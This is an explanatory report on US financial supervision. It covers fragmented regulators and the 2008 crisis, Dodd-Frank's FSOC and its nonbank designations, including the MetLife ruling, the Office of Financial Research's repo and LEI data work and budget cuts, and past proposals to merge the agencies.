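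A larger comparison might average out such national peculiarities. Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, compiled data on supervisory arrangements in 102 countries. They measured consolidation with an index of the kind economists use for market concentration, which sums the participants' squared shares. On such an index, three agencies with equal shares would score 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and a single agency would score 1. Countries with more consolidated supervision were less resilient in 2008 and 2009, the opposite of what supporters of a single regulator would predict. The central bank's role in supervision made no significant difference.

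This result does not show that consolidation did harm. Countries whose supervisors were more independent and accountable also did worse, and good governance is unlikely to have caused the losses. Todesco, in *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, a summary published by Bocconi University, adds that the quality of public regulation was also negatively associated with how well countries did. Rich countries with large financial sectors had probably both modernized their supervision and bought more of the risky securities. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because only about two dozen countries had a banking crisis in those years, and several of them held the same American mortgage debt.

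Some newer research focuses on the independence of supervisors instead of their number. A 2025 study by Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth examines whether independence affects financial stability. According to a World Bank blog post on the subject, its index measures legal independence, which may differ from independence in practice. Indexes of supervisory structure have the same weakness. For example, the OTS would have looked like a strong supervisor of Washington Mutual if judged by its formal powers.

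### What one regulator could have changed

If Congress had merged the federal bank and thrift agencies, the SEC and the CFTC in 2003, and given the new agency all their powers but no others, the effect would have varied widely from case to case.

| Case | Likely effect of a merger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | Small | The law of 2000 would still have ruled out capital and collateral requirements for the swaps, though staff from the bank agencies might have seen the danger sooner than the OTS did |
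| Bank-sponsored conduits | Small | All four bank and thrift agencies had agreed on the capital rule |
| Reserve Primary Fund | Small | The SEC had chosen to allow a fixed share price, and the run took two days |
| Repo market | Moderate | One agency would have seen both the dealers that borrowed and the money market funds that lent, but could not have set haircuts for the whole market |
| Bear Stearns | Moderate | The firm could not have picked the SEC over the Federal Reserve, though it could still have refused supervision of the parent company |
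| WaMu and IndyMac | Moderate | Thrifts could no longer have left for another federal agency, and the FDIC's examiners would not have had to ask for access |
| Countrywide | Large, but late | It would have had no other federal supervisor to move to, but it had already made most of its bad loans |

Merging the regulators would most plausibly have led to a better outcome at the thrifts. To improve the outcome elsewhere, a merger would also have needed new legal powers, above all over swaps, or officials who used their existing powers differently.

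People who blame the crisis on incentives, ideology and mispriced risk note that regulators in most agencies trusted high credit ratings and assumed that lenders would always accept good collateral. They argue that a merged agency would have hired the same people. Those who see fragmentation as a condition of the crisis reply that the divided structure created some of the bad incentives. For example, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) worried about losing thrifts because they could switch to another regulator.

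This reply is persuasive for the thrifts but less so for the largest banks and dealers, because even a sole national regulator competes with regulators abroad. In 2004 the American agencies heard that strict capital rules for conduits would favour foreign banks. The FSA had no domestic competitor, yet it was known for light-touch regulation while London was competing with New York for business.

A merger would also have silenced some of the objectors. Born questioned the exemption for swaps, the FDIC rated WaMu lower than the OTS did, and the states restricted loans that the OCC was willing to allow. These objections had little effect, but they came from separate agencies with their own legal standing.

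## The council of regulators and its power over nonbanks, 2010 to 2026

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. The act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision but left the other financial agencies separate, and it dealt with the gaps between them mostly by granting new powers. It created the CFPB and required advisers to most large hedge funds and private equity funds to register with the SEC. It also let the FDIC wind up a failing financial group even if the group was not a bank.

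Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to address risks that no single agency would notice or be responsible for. FSOC can recommend stricter rules to the agency that oversees a market, but it cannot write them itself. It can also place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision by designating it. The act also created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to supply FSOC with data.

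### Two agencies for swaps

Dodd-Frank ended most of the exemption that Congress had given swaps in 2000. Dealers now have to register and report their trades, and many standardized swaps must go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. But Congress split oversight of swaps between the SEC and the CFTC, using the same division it had already made for stock futures. The SEC regulates "security-based" swaps, which depend on one security, one loan, one company or a narrow index. The CFTC regulates swaps on interest rates, currencies, commodities and broad indexes. Both agencies regulate mixed swaps, such as one that pays based on a share price and the price of oil.

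Suppose one investor sells protection against default by nine companies, with $10 million on each, and another sells the same protection on those nine plus a tenth. If one of the nine defaults and its bonds recover 40 cents on the dollar, each investor pays $6 million. Yet the SEC regulates the first contract, because an index of nine or fewer companies counts as narrow. The CFTC regulates the second, as long as enough public information exists about the companies, because the index is also within the concentration limits. Each company makes up 10 percent of it, against a limit of 30, and any five make up 50 percent, against a limit of 60.

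Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, but dealers in security-based swaps did not have to register with the SEC until late 2021. Bank regulators set capital and collateral requirements for dealers that are banks. The Treasury exempted most foreign exchange swaps and forwards from clearing. Even so, the law closed the gap that had mattered most in 2008. A company selling the swaps that AIG sold would now have to register as a dealer and meet capital and collateral requirements. It would probably register with the SEC, because most of AIG's contracts covered individual securities.

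### FSOC's members and its power to recommend

FSOC has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other nine are the heads of the eight main federal agencies and an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. The directors of the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office attend without a vote, as do three state officials responsible for insurance, banking and securities. Because the states regulate insurers, the insurance expert's vote is the only one reserved for someone who knows the industry. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) lists nobody in that seat at the 15 July 2026 meeting.

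When FSOC wants stricter rules for an activity, it consults the agency that regulates it, asks for public comments and then issues a recommendation. The agency must adopt the recommended standards or explain within 90 days why it will not. If the activity has no regulator, FSOC can only ask Congress to pass a law.

### Money market funds as a test

FSOC came close to using this power in 2012. After the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, the SEC had required money market funds to hold more liquid assets but had kept the fixed $1 share price. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, wanted to require funds either to let the price float or to hold a capital reserve and limit withdrawals. In August 2012 she called off a vote on the plan because three of the five commissioners opposed it. The fund industry argued that a floating price would drive away investors and cut off a source of short-term credit for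 companies and cities. One of the three commissioners wanted a study of the earlier changes first.

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged FSOC to act, and in November it published three options for comment, all based on a floating price or a capital reserve. FSOC never issued a final recommendation, because the SEC took the subject up again in 2013. FSOC's pressure probably helped bring that about, but by then the SEC also had a new chair and its staff had finished the study.

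The SEC adopted its new rules in July 2014 by a 3–2 vote. Institutional funds that held corporate or municipal debt had to let their share price float, while government funds and funds for individuals could keep the $1 price. If less than 30 percent of a fund's assets could be turned into cash within a week, its board could charge a fee on withdrawals or suspend them for up to ten business days.

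That threshold created a new reason to run. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, of which $35 are liquid, and pays withdrawals of x from the liquid part. It reaches the threshold when

(35 − x)/(100 − x) = 0.30,

which gives x of about 7.1. Once investors have withdrawn a little over 7 percent of the fund, the rest may find their money locked up, so each has an incentive to leave before that point.

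In March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States, institutional funds holding company debt lost about 30 percent of their assets in two weeks. The Federal Reserve again had to set up emergency lending to stop the withdrawals. No fund had charged a fee or suspended withdrawals. Investors were selling almost everything for cash that month, so the threshold cannot explain the whole run, but funds closer to it had heavier withdrawals.

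The SEC changed course in July 2023, again by three votes to two. It removed funds' power to suspend withdrawals when liquidity ran low and raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets to 50 percent. Institutional funds holding company or municipal debt must now charge departing investors a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent in a day, unless the cost to the fund is negligible.

FSOC got a reluctant SEC to reconsider but did not control the result. FSOC's three main options included neither the threshold nor the power to suspend withdrawals. The SEC took almost six years after the 2008 run to change the fixed price, and another nine to remove a weakness in the new rules.

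### How FSOC designates a company

Designation gives FSOC more direct power. It applies only to companies that earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85 percent of their assets in them. FSOC must find that serious financial distress at the company, or the company's activities, size or connections, could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, according to FSOC's proposed guidance in the Federal Register (2026). With ten members, that means seven votes, and the Treasury Secretary, as chair, can block any designation.

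Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to weigh, including the company's debt, its reliance on short-term funding, its links to other large firms, its importance as a lender and how closely other agencies already regulate it. In the first stage of a review, FSOC relies mostly on public information and data from regulators, and it must notify the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to begin a second stage. In the second stage, it collects information from the company itself. FSOC may then propose a designation. The company can ask for a hearing before the final vote and can challenge the result in court. FSOC can act faster in an emergency.

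The Federal Reserve must set capital requirements and leverage limits for a designated company, along with rules on liquidity, risk management and large exposures. It may also limit the company's short-term debt. The company must write a plan for its orderly failure. The Federal Reserve tailors these standards after the designation, so FSOC has to decide whether to designate a company without knowing exactly what requirements will follow.

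### Four designations and the MetLife case

FSOC has designated four companies under this power, and by late 2018 none of them remained under it.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC voted to release it after it had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC released it after it had sold more than half its assets |
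| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC concluded that its distress would not threaten the system |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court rescinded the designation |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. It relied heavily on commercial paper in 2008, but by 2016 it was much smaller and had far less short-term debt. Its parent also had business reasons to leave finance, so designation was not the only cause.

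Only MetLife sued, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted. FSOC had voted 9 to 1 to designate the company, after 12 staff meetings with it and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. Roy Woodall, the member with insurance expertise, cast the only vote against. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected MetLife's claim that its foreign business did not count as financial activity, but rescinded the designation for other reasons.

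In its 2012 guidance, FSOC said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, it assumed distress and studied only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge and explain the change. FSOC's lawyers argued that requiring it to estimate the chance of distress would impose an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard.

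The guidance also required a threat of significant damage to the economy. FSOC added up others' exposure to MetLife, including $30.6 billion in one class of securities, but did not estimate how much they would actually lose if it failed. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion for collateral. Suppose, for example, that a bank has lent an insurer $10 billion against $6 billion of collateral. If the insurer fails and the bank recovers half of the unsecured $4 billion, it loses $2 billion, but FSOC's method would count all $10 billion. FSOC answered that lenders who seize collateral may sell it, pushing down prices for everyone else. This had happened in the repo market in 2008, but Collyer objected that FSOC had not measured this effect either.

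Collyer's last ground was that FSOC had refused to consider the cost of designation because it read the Dodd-Frank Act as not requiring it to. MetLife said that designation could cost it billions of dollars. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that had faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost.

The government promised to appeal, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported. It did, but the two sides ended the case in January 2018, under the next administration, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's decision.

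### Guidance that changes with the administration

FSOC has rewritten its approach after changes of administration. In 2019 it adopted guidance that made designation a last resort, and in 2023 it reversed this. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to the U.S. Treasury.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
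| First step | Work with regulators on the risky activity | Whichever tool suits the risk | Work with regulators on the risky activity |
| Weigh costs and benefits before designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess the likelihood of distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a "threat" | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

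The tests of cost and likelihood follow both the MetLife ruling and the 2019 guidance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal also adds new steps. FSOC could ask an agency in writing what it intends to do about a risk. Before designating a company, FSOC would identify changes that the company or its regulators could make, and would generally expect them to deal with the risk within 180 days. It would also treat regulation so burdensome that it holds back economic growth as a possible risk to stability.

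Addressing an activity across a whole market has the advantage of covering competing firms alike. If FSOC designates only one insurer, its competitors can carry on the same business under lighter rules, and some of the risk may move to them. But Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the new approach as creating a longer and narrower path to designation, and FSOC concedes in the Federal Register that it may delay action where designation would work better.

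The proposal was still not final in mid-July 2026. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) reports votes at the 29 September meeting only on earlier minutes and a $9.3 million budget for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Whether FSOC is arbitrary or too weak

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported MetLife in court, argued that FSOC had stated conclusions without reasoning and ignored the history of insurance. The criticism has some force in MetLife's case, since FSOC never estimated the losses on which its argument depended. A company facing costly supervision can reasonably expect the agency to show how the company's failure would do the damage.

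Deciding how much proof to require before a crisis is harder. A test based on a company's recent record would probably have cleared AIG while it was selling its swaps. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this by assuming general financial stress and by not requiring FSOC to find that distress is reasonably likely. The costs of designation would still be easier to estimate than the benefits of preventing a crisis, which favours not designating a company.

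Those who consider FSOC too weak can point out that it has designated no nonbank since 2014. It made no designations even after its 2023 guidance removed the tests of cost and likelihood, so legal obstacles explain only part of its inactivity. Its members also have their own agencies' authority to protect, and a designation can imply that one of those agencies has failed to control a risk.

The evidence better supports the criticism that FSOC was weak. Collyer objected to the quality of one decision, and FSOC could have met most of her objections by estimating losses, weighing costs and explaining its change of policy, but it never tried again to designate MetLife.

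### Nonbank finance and private credit today

Nonbank finance, which FSOC was meant to watch, has kept growing. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body of central banks and regulators, put nonbank financial assets at $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51 percent of all financial assets worldwide. They grew 9.4 percent that year, compared with 4.7 percent for banks, partly because asset prices rose. The figure covers 29 jurisdictions and includes pension funds and insurers, most of which face little danger of a run. A narrower measure of activities that resemble banking came to $76.3 trillion, up 12 percent, according to American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024*.

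Private credit, in which funds and other nonbanks negotiate loans directly with companies, is much smaller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Private Credit* (2026) cites estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Many of these funds lock up investors' money for years, so they are less vulnerable to runs than the conduits of 2007 were. But more of them now let investors withdraw, even though the loans are hard to sell.

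The funds also borrow. Suppose a fund makes $100 of loans with $60 from investors and $40 from a bank, and the investors borrowed half of their $60. A loss of $10 is 10 percent of the loans, about 17 percent of the fund's capital and 33 percent of the investors' own money. The bank's loan is still fully covered, but the bank may not know about the investors' debts. The Financial Stability Board warned in May 2026 that private credit had not been tested in a long downturn, and listed opaque valuations and this layering of debt among the dangers.

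Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 showed how little lenders can know about their borrowers. Tricolor sold and financed cars for buyers with weak credit, and First Brands made car parts. Creditors alleged that both had pledged the same collateral to more than one lender. Private credit funds lost money, and so did banks, including JPMorgan, which wrote off $170 million on Tricolor. In February 2026 the fund manager Blue Owl ended regular withdrawals from one of its private credit funds for individual investors and said it would repay them as it sold or collected loans.

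| Part of the market | Who oversees it | What that agency may not see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit fund and its adviser | SEC, which receives confidential reports on larger private funds | It cannot set capital requirements for a private fund |
| Bank lending to the fund | Federal Reserve, OCC or FDIC | The investors' own debts, and often the fund's other lenders |
| Life insurer investing in the loans | State insurance departments | The fund's position as a whole |
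| Company that borrows | Usually no financial regulator | Its total debts, if it is privately owned |

Vigna (2026) argues in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* that this limited view of nonbanks is a problem for banks because they are lending more to the sector. Many banks also struggle to add up their own exposures, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Bank regulators could at least demand better information from banks and require more capital for these loans without FSOC's help.

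Designating one large manager for supervision would leave much of the market untouched, because the loans sit in many separate funds and investors rather than the manager bear most of the losses. A recommendation could cover the whole activity, but the SEC could decline to follow it, and only Congress can give the SEC the power to set capital requirements for private funds.

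## The Office of Financial Research and the data no agency had, 2010 to 2026

When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, no agency could say which firms had lent to it or sold credit default swaps on its debt. Some guessed that these swaps totaled as much as $400 billion. A month later the sellers settled the contracts with net payments of only about $5.2 billion, because most firms had bought nearly as much protection as they had sold. Until then, lenders had good reason to avoid any firm that might be exposed, and regulators didn't have the data to reassure them.

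Bank examiners could see each bank's dealings with Lehman, and the SEC could see the records of Lehman's brokerage subsidiary. But Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries, and firms recorded the same subsidiary under different names and codes, so nobody could simply add up the records. Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) in 2010 to collect data from across the agencies for FSOC and put it into a common form.

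### The OFR's powers and its place in the Treasury

The OFR supervises no firms, but it can require regular reports from any financial company to find out whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens financial stability. Under the U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units*, the OFR must first coordinate with the company's regulator and use that regulator's data whenever possible. The director can also subpoena data after finding in writing that the OFR needs them, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena.

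The OFR can also write rules to standardize the data that agencies collect for FSOC. If an agency has not applied such a rule after three years, the OFR itself may apply it to that agency's firms. But the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* preserves each agency's authority to collect data in whatever format it needs, so two agencies can still ask one firm for similar data in different formats.

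The OFR is only partly independent. The President appoints its director for six years with the Senate's consent, and no official may review the director's testimony to Congress in advance. Fees on bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and on nonbanks under Federal Reserve supervision fund the OFR, so it does not need an annual vote of Congress. But the OFR is part of the Treasury, and the U.S. Code requires the director to consult the Treasury Secretary, who chairs FSOC, on the office's budget and staffing.

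### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other legal body that takes part in financial transactions. The first four characters show which organization issued the code, the next fourteen identify the entity, and the last two are check digits. To test a code, a computer replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the resulting number by 97. If the remainder is not 1, the code is invalid. A public database lists the name and address of the entity behind each code, and its parent companies if it has reported them.

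Suppose three banks have lent $2 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion to the same fund but recorded its name in three different ways. A computer matching names might count the fund as three separate borrowers. If all three banks use the fund's LEI, the computer finds one borrower with $6 billion of debt. Any loans that the banks do not report would still be missing from that total.

The OFR called for such a standard in November 2010, and the G20 governments later backed it. Since 2012 the CFTC has required the code, or an early version of it, in reports on swaps. Issuers worldwide had assigned about 3.08 million codes by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, up from 1.97 million four years earlier, according to the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for 2027.

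The records are still incomplete. For *Sizing the U.S. Cross-Border Repo Market* (2026), OFR researchers used LEIs to identify where the parties to repos were based, but had to fill in some locations by hand. Wider use of data standards depends on other agencies. By the OFR's count, financial data standards were added to rules and regulations seven times in fiscal year 2024 and never in 2025. It attributes the drop to the administration's deregulatory policy.

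### The blind spot in the repo market

Some repos, like many swaps, go through a clearing house. In others, called tri-party repos, a custodian bank looks after the collateral. Many repos use neither, and these non-centrally cleared bilateral repos (NCCBR) leave no central record. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998, had traded repos with 75 counterparties. Many of them reportedly did not know its total exposure, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024).

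The OFR dealt with the easier parts of the market first. Its Short-Term Funding Monitor, a public website, publishes daily figures on repo transactions, using tri-party data that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects and data that the OFR itself collects from the clearing house. The figures show whether borrowing is becoming more expensive or moving from one part of the market to another, but they do not cover uncleared bilateral repo.

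FSOC first called for a permanent collection of repo data in 2016. Officials could not see large parts of the market when repo rates jumped in September 2019, or when trouble in the Treasury market spread to repo in March 2020. In June 2022 the OFR ran a pilot with nine dealers that volunteered their data. It proposed a rule in January 2023 and adopted it in May 2024.

The rule applies to brokers, dealers and other financial companies with at least $10 billion of borrowing and guarantees in uncleared bilateral repo. By 11 a.m. the next business day, each firm sends the OFR 32 items of data on every transaction, including the names of both parties, the amount of cash and the interest rate. Brokers and dealers began reporting in December 2024. The other firms followed in July 2025, after the OFR gave them 90 more days.

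### Volumes and haircuts

The new reports let the OFR measure the whole market from actual transactions for the first time. Its *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) gives these daily averages for the third quarter of 2025.

| Part of the market | Outstanding repo | Share backed by Treasury securities |
|---|---|---|
| Centrally cleared | $4.4 trillion | 88.9% |
| Tri-party, not cleared | $3.1 trillion | 52.6% |
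| Bilateral, not cleared | $5.0 trillion | 61.8% |
| Whole market | $12.6 trillion | 69.4% |

Non-centrally cleared bilateral repo (NCCBR), the part of the repo market that officials could not see, turned out to be the largest. The OFR had earlier put it at a little over $2 trillion. The Risk.net headline *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected* exaggerates the surprise, because most of the repos that firms began reporting in July 2025 were in foreign currencies. The total for the whole market was only about $700 billion above previous estimates.

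The OFR also learned more about haircuts, which limit how much a fund can borrow. If the haircut is a fraction h of the collateral, a fund can hold securities worth up to 1/h times its own money, or 50 times at a haircut of 2 percent. A zero haircut sets no limit. In the pilot, 70 percent of outstanding repo had a zero haircut, which worried many people.

In the first five months of 2025, the zero-haircut share was 56 percent, according to *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025). About half of the zero-haircut repo was between companies in the same group. Excluding those trades, the share was 42 percent overall but 65 percent for hedge funds. Haircuts hardly changed during the market turmoil of April 2025.

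A zero haircut does not always leave the lender unprotected, because the borrower may have an offsetting position with the same dealer. The OFR planned to ask about these arrangements, known as netting, but dropped the question after two commenters said that firms do not record netting trade by trade and would have to make subjective judgments. The daily data therefore show how often lenders ask for no extra collateral, but not how often they have no other protection.

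Better data have led the OFR to revise one of its forecasts. In December 2023 the SEC required much of the repo backed by Treasury securities to go through a clearing house. In 2024 the OFR expected the rule to shrink uncleared bilateral repo to between $300 billion and $600 billion. The OFR's *A Closer Look at the U.S. NCCBR Market* (2026), which Crane Data quotes at length, estimates that only about $1.5 trillion of the $5 trillion would move to clearing. Much of the rest has foreign collateral, has no fixed end date or is between affiliates.

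### Archegos and its five-sided position

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of one trader, Bill Hwang, so it did not have to register with the SEC or file the reports required of hedge fund advisers. It bet on shares through total return swaps, in which a bank usually buys the shares and passes on their gains, while the client pays a financing charge and covers any losses. Because the bank owned the shares, Archegos did not have to disclose its stakes as a large shareholder would.

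Suppose a client with $4 billion takes out swaps on $20 billion of one company's shares, divided equally among five banks, and gives each bank $800 million as collateral.

| | What one bank can see | The client's whole position |
|---|---|---|
| Shares behind the swaps | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Collateral | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |
| Position as a multiple of the client's money | 1 | 5 |
| Loss if the shares fall 20 percent | $0.8 billion | $4 billion, all the client has |

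Each bank thinks the client could survive that fall with most of its money left. Each plans to sell $4 billion of shares if the client defaults, without knowing that four others will sell the same shares on the same day. When a client spreads its position equally over n banks, its true leverage is n times what any one bank can calculate from its own books.

According to the Office of Financial Research, Archegos had borrowed about $30 billion through its swaps. When share prices fell in March 2021, it could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral. The banks sold the shares and together lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

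Banks could not rely on what Archegos told them. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of a fraud that included misleading them. But missing data were only part of the problem. An investigation for Credit Suisse found that the bank's managers had received many warnings about the size and risk of the position and had failed to act on them.

By then the OFR had existed for more than ten years and could demand data from the banks, but it had not set up a collection covering these swaps. Dealers began reporting security-based swaps to central databases in November 2021, eight months after the collapse. The SEC can now add up one client's swaps across dealers. The banks still cannot see each other's trades, and the OFR's repo collection does not include swaps.

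### Hedge funds in the Treasury market, March 2020

Hedge funds hold many Treasury securities for the basis trade, which exploits a small difference between the price of a security and the price of a future on it. Suppose a fund buys a security for $100 and sells a future that will bring in $100.10 after all costs. If the fund borrows $98 of the purchase price through repo, its 10 cents of profit is a 5 percent return on its own $2. But if the security first falls by 50 cents against the future, the fund has a paper loss of a quarter of its $2 and may have to sell before the two prices converge.

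In March 2020, as investors around the world sold Treasury securities for cash, many hedge funds lost money on their Treasury trades and sold too. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of Treasury securities within weeks to calm the market. Officials found it hard to judge how much hedge funds had added to the selling. The CFTC had weekly figures on futures. The SEC had confidential reports from fund advisers, but these were quarterly and arrived weeks after the quarter ended. Much of the funds' borrowing was in uncleared bilateral repo, where regulators had no transaction data.

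Officials can now see that borrowing every day, but not the securities themselves. Hedge funds still do not report their Treasury securities separately from derivatives, according to *Hedge Funds’ Cash Treasury Holdings Reach $2 Trillion* (2026). OFR researchers have to estimate the holdings by subtracting the futures in the CFTC's data from the funds' total Treasury exposure in the SEC's reports. The result is about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or 7 percent of the market and nearly three times the amount five years earlier. Published estimates of the basis trade alone range from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion. Some of that range reflects growth in the trade between studies, but the spread leaves officials unsure how much hedge funds might have to sell in a crisis.

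### Arguments over the office

Critics call the OFR slow, and the repo collection supports their view because the rule came eight years after FSOC asked for the data. Some of the delay arose because the law makes the OFR consult other agencies and because the first Trump administration shrank it. Its first director, Richard Berner, left at the end of 2017. In August 2018 it began laying off 40 people as part of a plan to cut its budget by a quarter, to about $76 million, according to a Reuters report relayed by Competition Policy International's *US*.

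Firms complained about the cost of reporting. Some wanted 12 or 18 months to prepare and up to three days to file each report. The OFR had proposed giving firms 90 days to prepare after the rule took effect. It extended this to 150 days for dealers and 270 for other firms, but still required each report by the next morning.

Republicans in Congress say the OFR duplicates work FSOC could do itself. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs, replied in a June 2025 letter that it fills gaps in research and data. Their argument is strong for repo, because no other agency had collected data on the missing transactions. It is weaker for general research on financial stability, because the Federal Reserve also produces a lot of it.

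### Budget, staff and attempts at abolition

Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills aimed at the OFR in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*. The budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025 would have ended the office's funding, according to Risk.net's *Saved by the Byrd?*. The OFR survived because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill. The Treasury then made its own deep cuts to the office.

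| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 |

The 2026 figure includes about $23.5 million in one-time costs of cutting staff. Without those costs, the OFR's 2026 spending was already close to its 2027 level. The centre that manages its data is going from 29 staff to 10. The OFR has also closed a computing platform it had built for all FSOC member agencies to share.

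According to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026), the OFR had about 100 employees in March 2026, down from 196 at the start of President Trump's second term, and planned layoffs that would leave it with 70 by mid-May. Lincoln Foran, who had recently joined and was serving as director, announced the layoffs at a staff meeting called at an hour's notice. The OFR told employees that the layoffs were necessary because the Treasury had decided to cut its budget. The OFR was funded by fees to protect it from Congress, but this did not stop the Treasury from reducing its budget.

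The OFR says it is concentrating on its core duties and using AI tools, including an internal chatbot, to work more efficiently. The cuts do little to reduce the federal deficit because large banks pay for the office. One employee told Government Executive that the administration did not want risks pointed out. The OFR kept publishing after the planned layoff date, and its studies of uncleared repo and hedge funds' Treasury holdings appeared in August 2026.

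Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill in January 2026 that would give the director sole control of the budget and staffing and set minimum levels for both, according to Congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). The site lists no progress on the bill since then.

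## Why the agencies were almost never merged, 1949 to 2026

Congress created FSOC and the OFR to coordinate agencies that it had decided not to merge. It had made the same decision many times before. Brown's *Prior Proposals to Consolidate Federal Financial Regulators*, a history written for the Volcker Alliance think tank, finds merger plans in almost every decade since 1913. Congress merged agencies only twice, in 1989 and 2010, each time after a crisis had discredited the agency it abolished.

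### From the Hoover Commission to the Bush Task Group

In 1949 a commission on government efficiency under former president Herbert Hoover proposed moving the FDIC into the Treasury, which already housed the OCC. Two of its task forces wanted the Federal Reserve to supervise banks instead. In 1950 President Truman sent Congress a narrower plan to give the OCC's powers to the Treasury Secretary. The American Bankers Association objected that a political official would control bank supervision. It also doubted that the government would save money, since fees from banks already paid for the OCC. The Senate rejected the plan that May.

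In 1971, President Nixon's Hunt Commission proposed a reshuffle more than a merger. One new agency would supervise national banks and thrifts, another would take over the supervision of state banks from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and a third would insure deposits. The staff of a House banking subcommittee thought this did too little, because the regulators of national and state banks would still compete for banks to supervise, and preferred a single Federal Banking Commission. The bills that followed left out the Hunt Commission's reorganization, although Congress later enacted many of its other ideas.

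*Blueprint for Reform* (1984) was the report of the Task Group on Regulation of Financial Services, which Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired and on which the agencies had seats. It proposed limiting the FDIC to insurance and turning the OCC into a larger Federal Banking Agency inside the Treasury. The Federal Reserve would have kept supervision of state banks and the largest bank holding companies, those with at least 0.5 percent of all bank holding company assets, or about $12.5 billion at the time. It would have lost supervision of most other holding companies whose main bank had a national charter.

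Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that a central bank needs direct knowledge of banks and that an agency in the Treasury would face political pressure. Congress passed no law. In 1991, when Bush was president, his Treasury revived many of the proposals, but they failed again.

### The Clinton plan and the Federal Reserve

In November 1993 Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen proposed moving all federal supervision of banks and thrifts into one independent commission. The OCC and the OTS would disappear, the FDIC would only insure deposits, and the Federal Reserve would keep monetary policy and emergency lending. Bentsen said it made "no sense to have four separate agencies", but the Federal Reserve was unenthusiastic and the banks were lukewarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Seeks Single Overseer of Banks, Thrifts* (1993). The chairmen of both banking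 committees had already introduced similar bills.

The Federal Reserve wanted to keep supervising some 70 to 100 large institutions, along with companies whose main bank was a state member bank. In *Bank Regulator Consolidation*, a White House memo, Seidman (1993) attributed this mainly to "prestige, turf, and the desire to keep the Reserve Banks in business". She was writing for the other side of the negotiation, so the memo is better evidence of how the White House saw the dispute than of the Federal Reserve's motives.

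The Federal Reserve also argued that it could not manage a crisis without the skills and authority that come from supervising banks. The administration replied that the Federal Reserve examined only six of the 25 largest banking organizations. Under the plan, the Federal Reserve could join examinations of all the largest ones and would have a seat on the commission's board. An opinion article in American Banker called the commission an attack on the central bank's independence, because the president would control at least three of the commission's five votes.

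State-chartered banks had a financial reason to worry. National banks paid the OCC for their examinations, while other federal agencies examined state banks at little or no charge. The plan would have exempted a state bank's first $1 billion of assets from fees and charged at most half the national rate on the rest. A state bank with $3 billion of assets would have paid at most a third of what a national bank of the same size paid. Even with this concession, the American Bankers Association warned that a single federal regulator would leave little difference between a state and a national charter.

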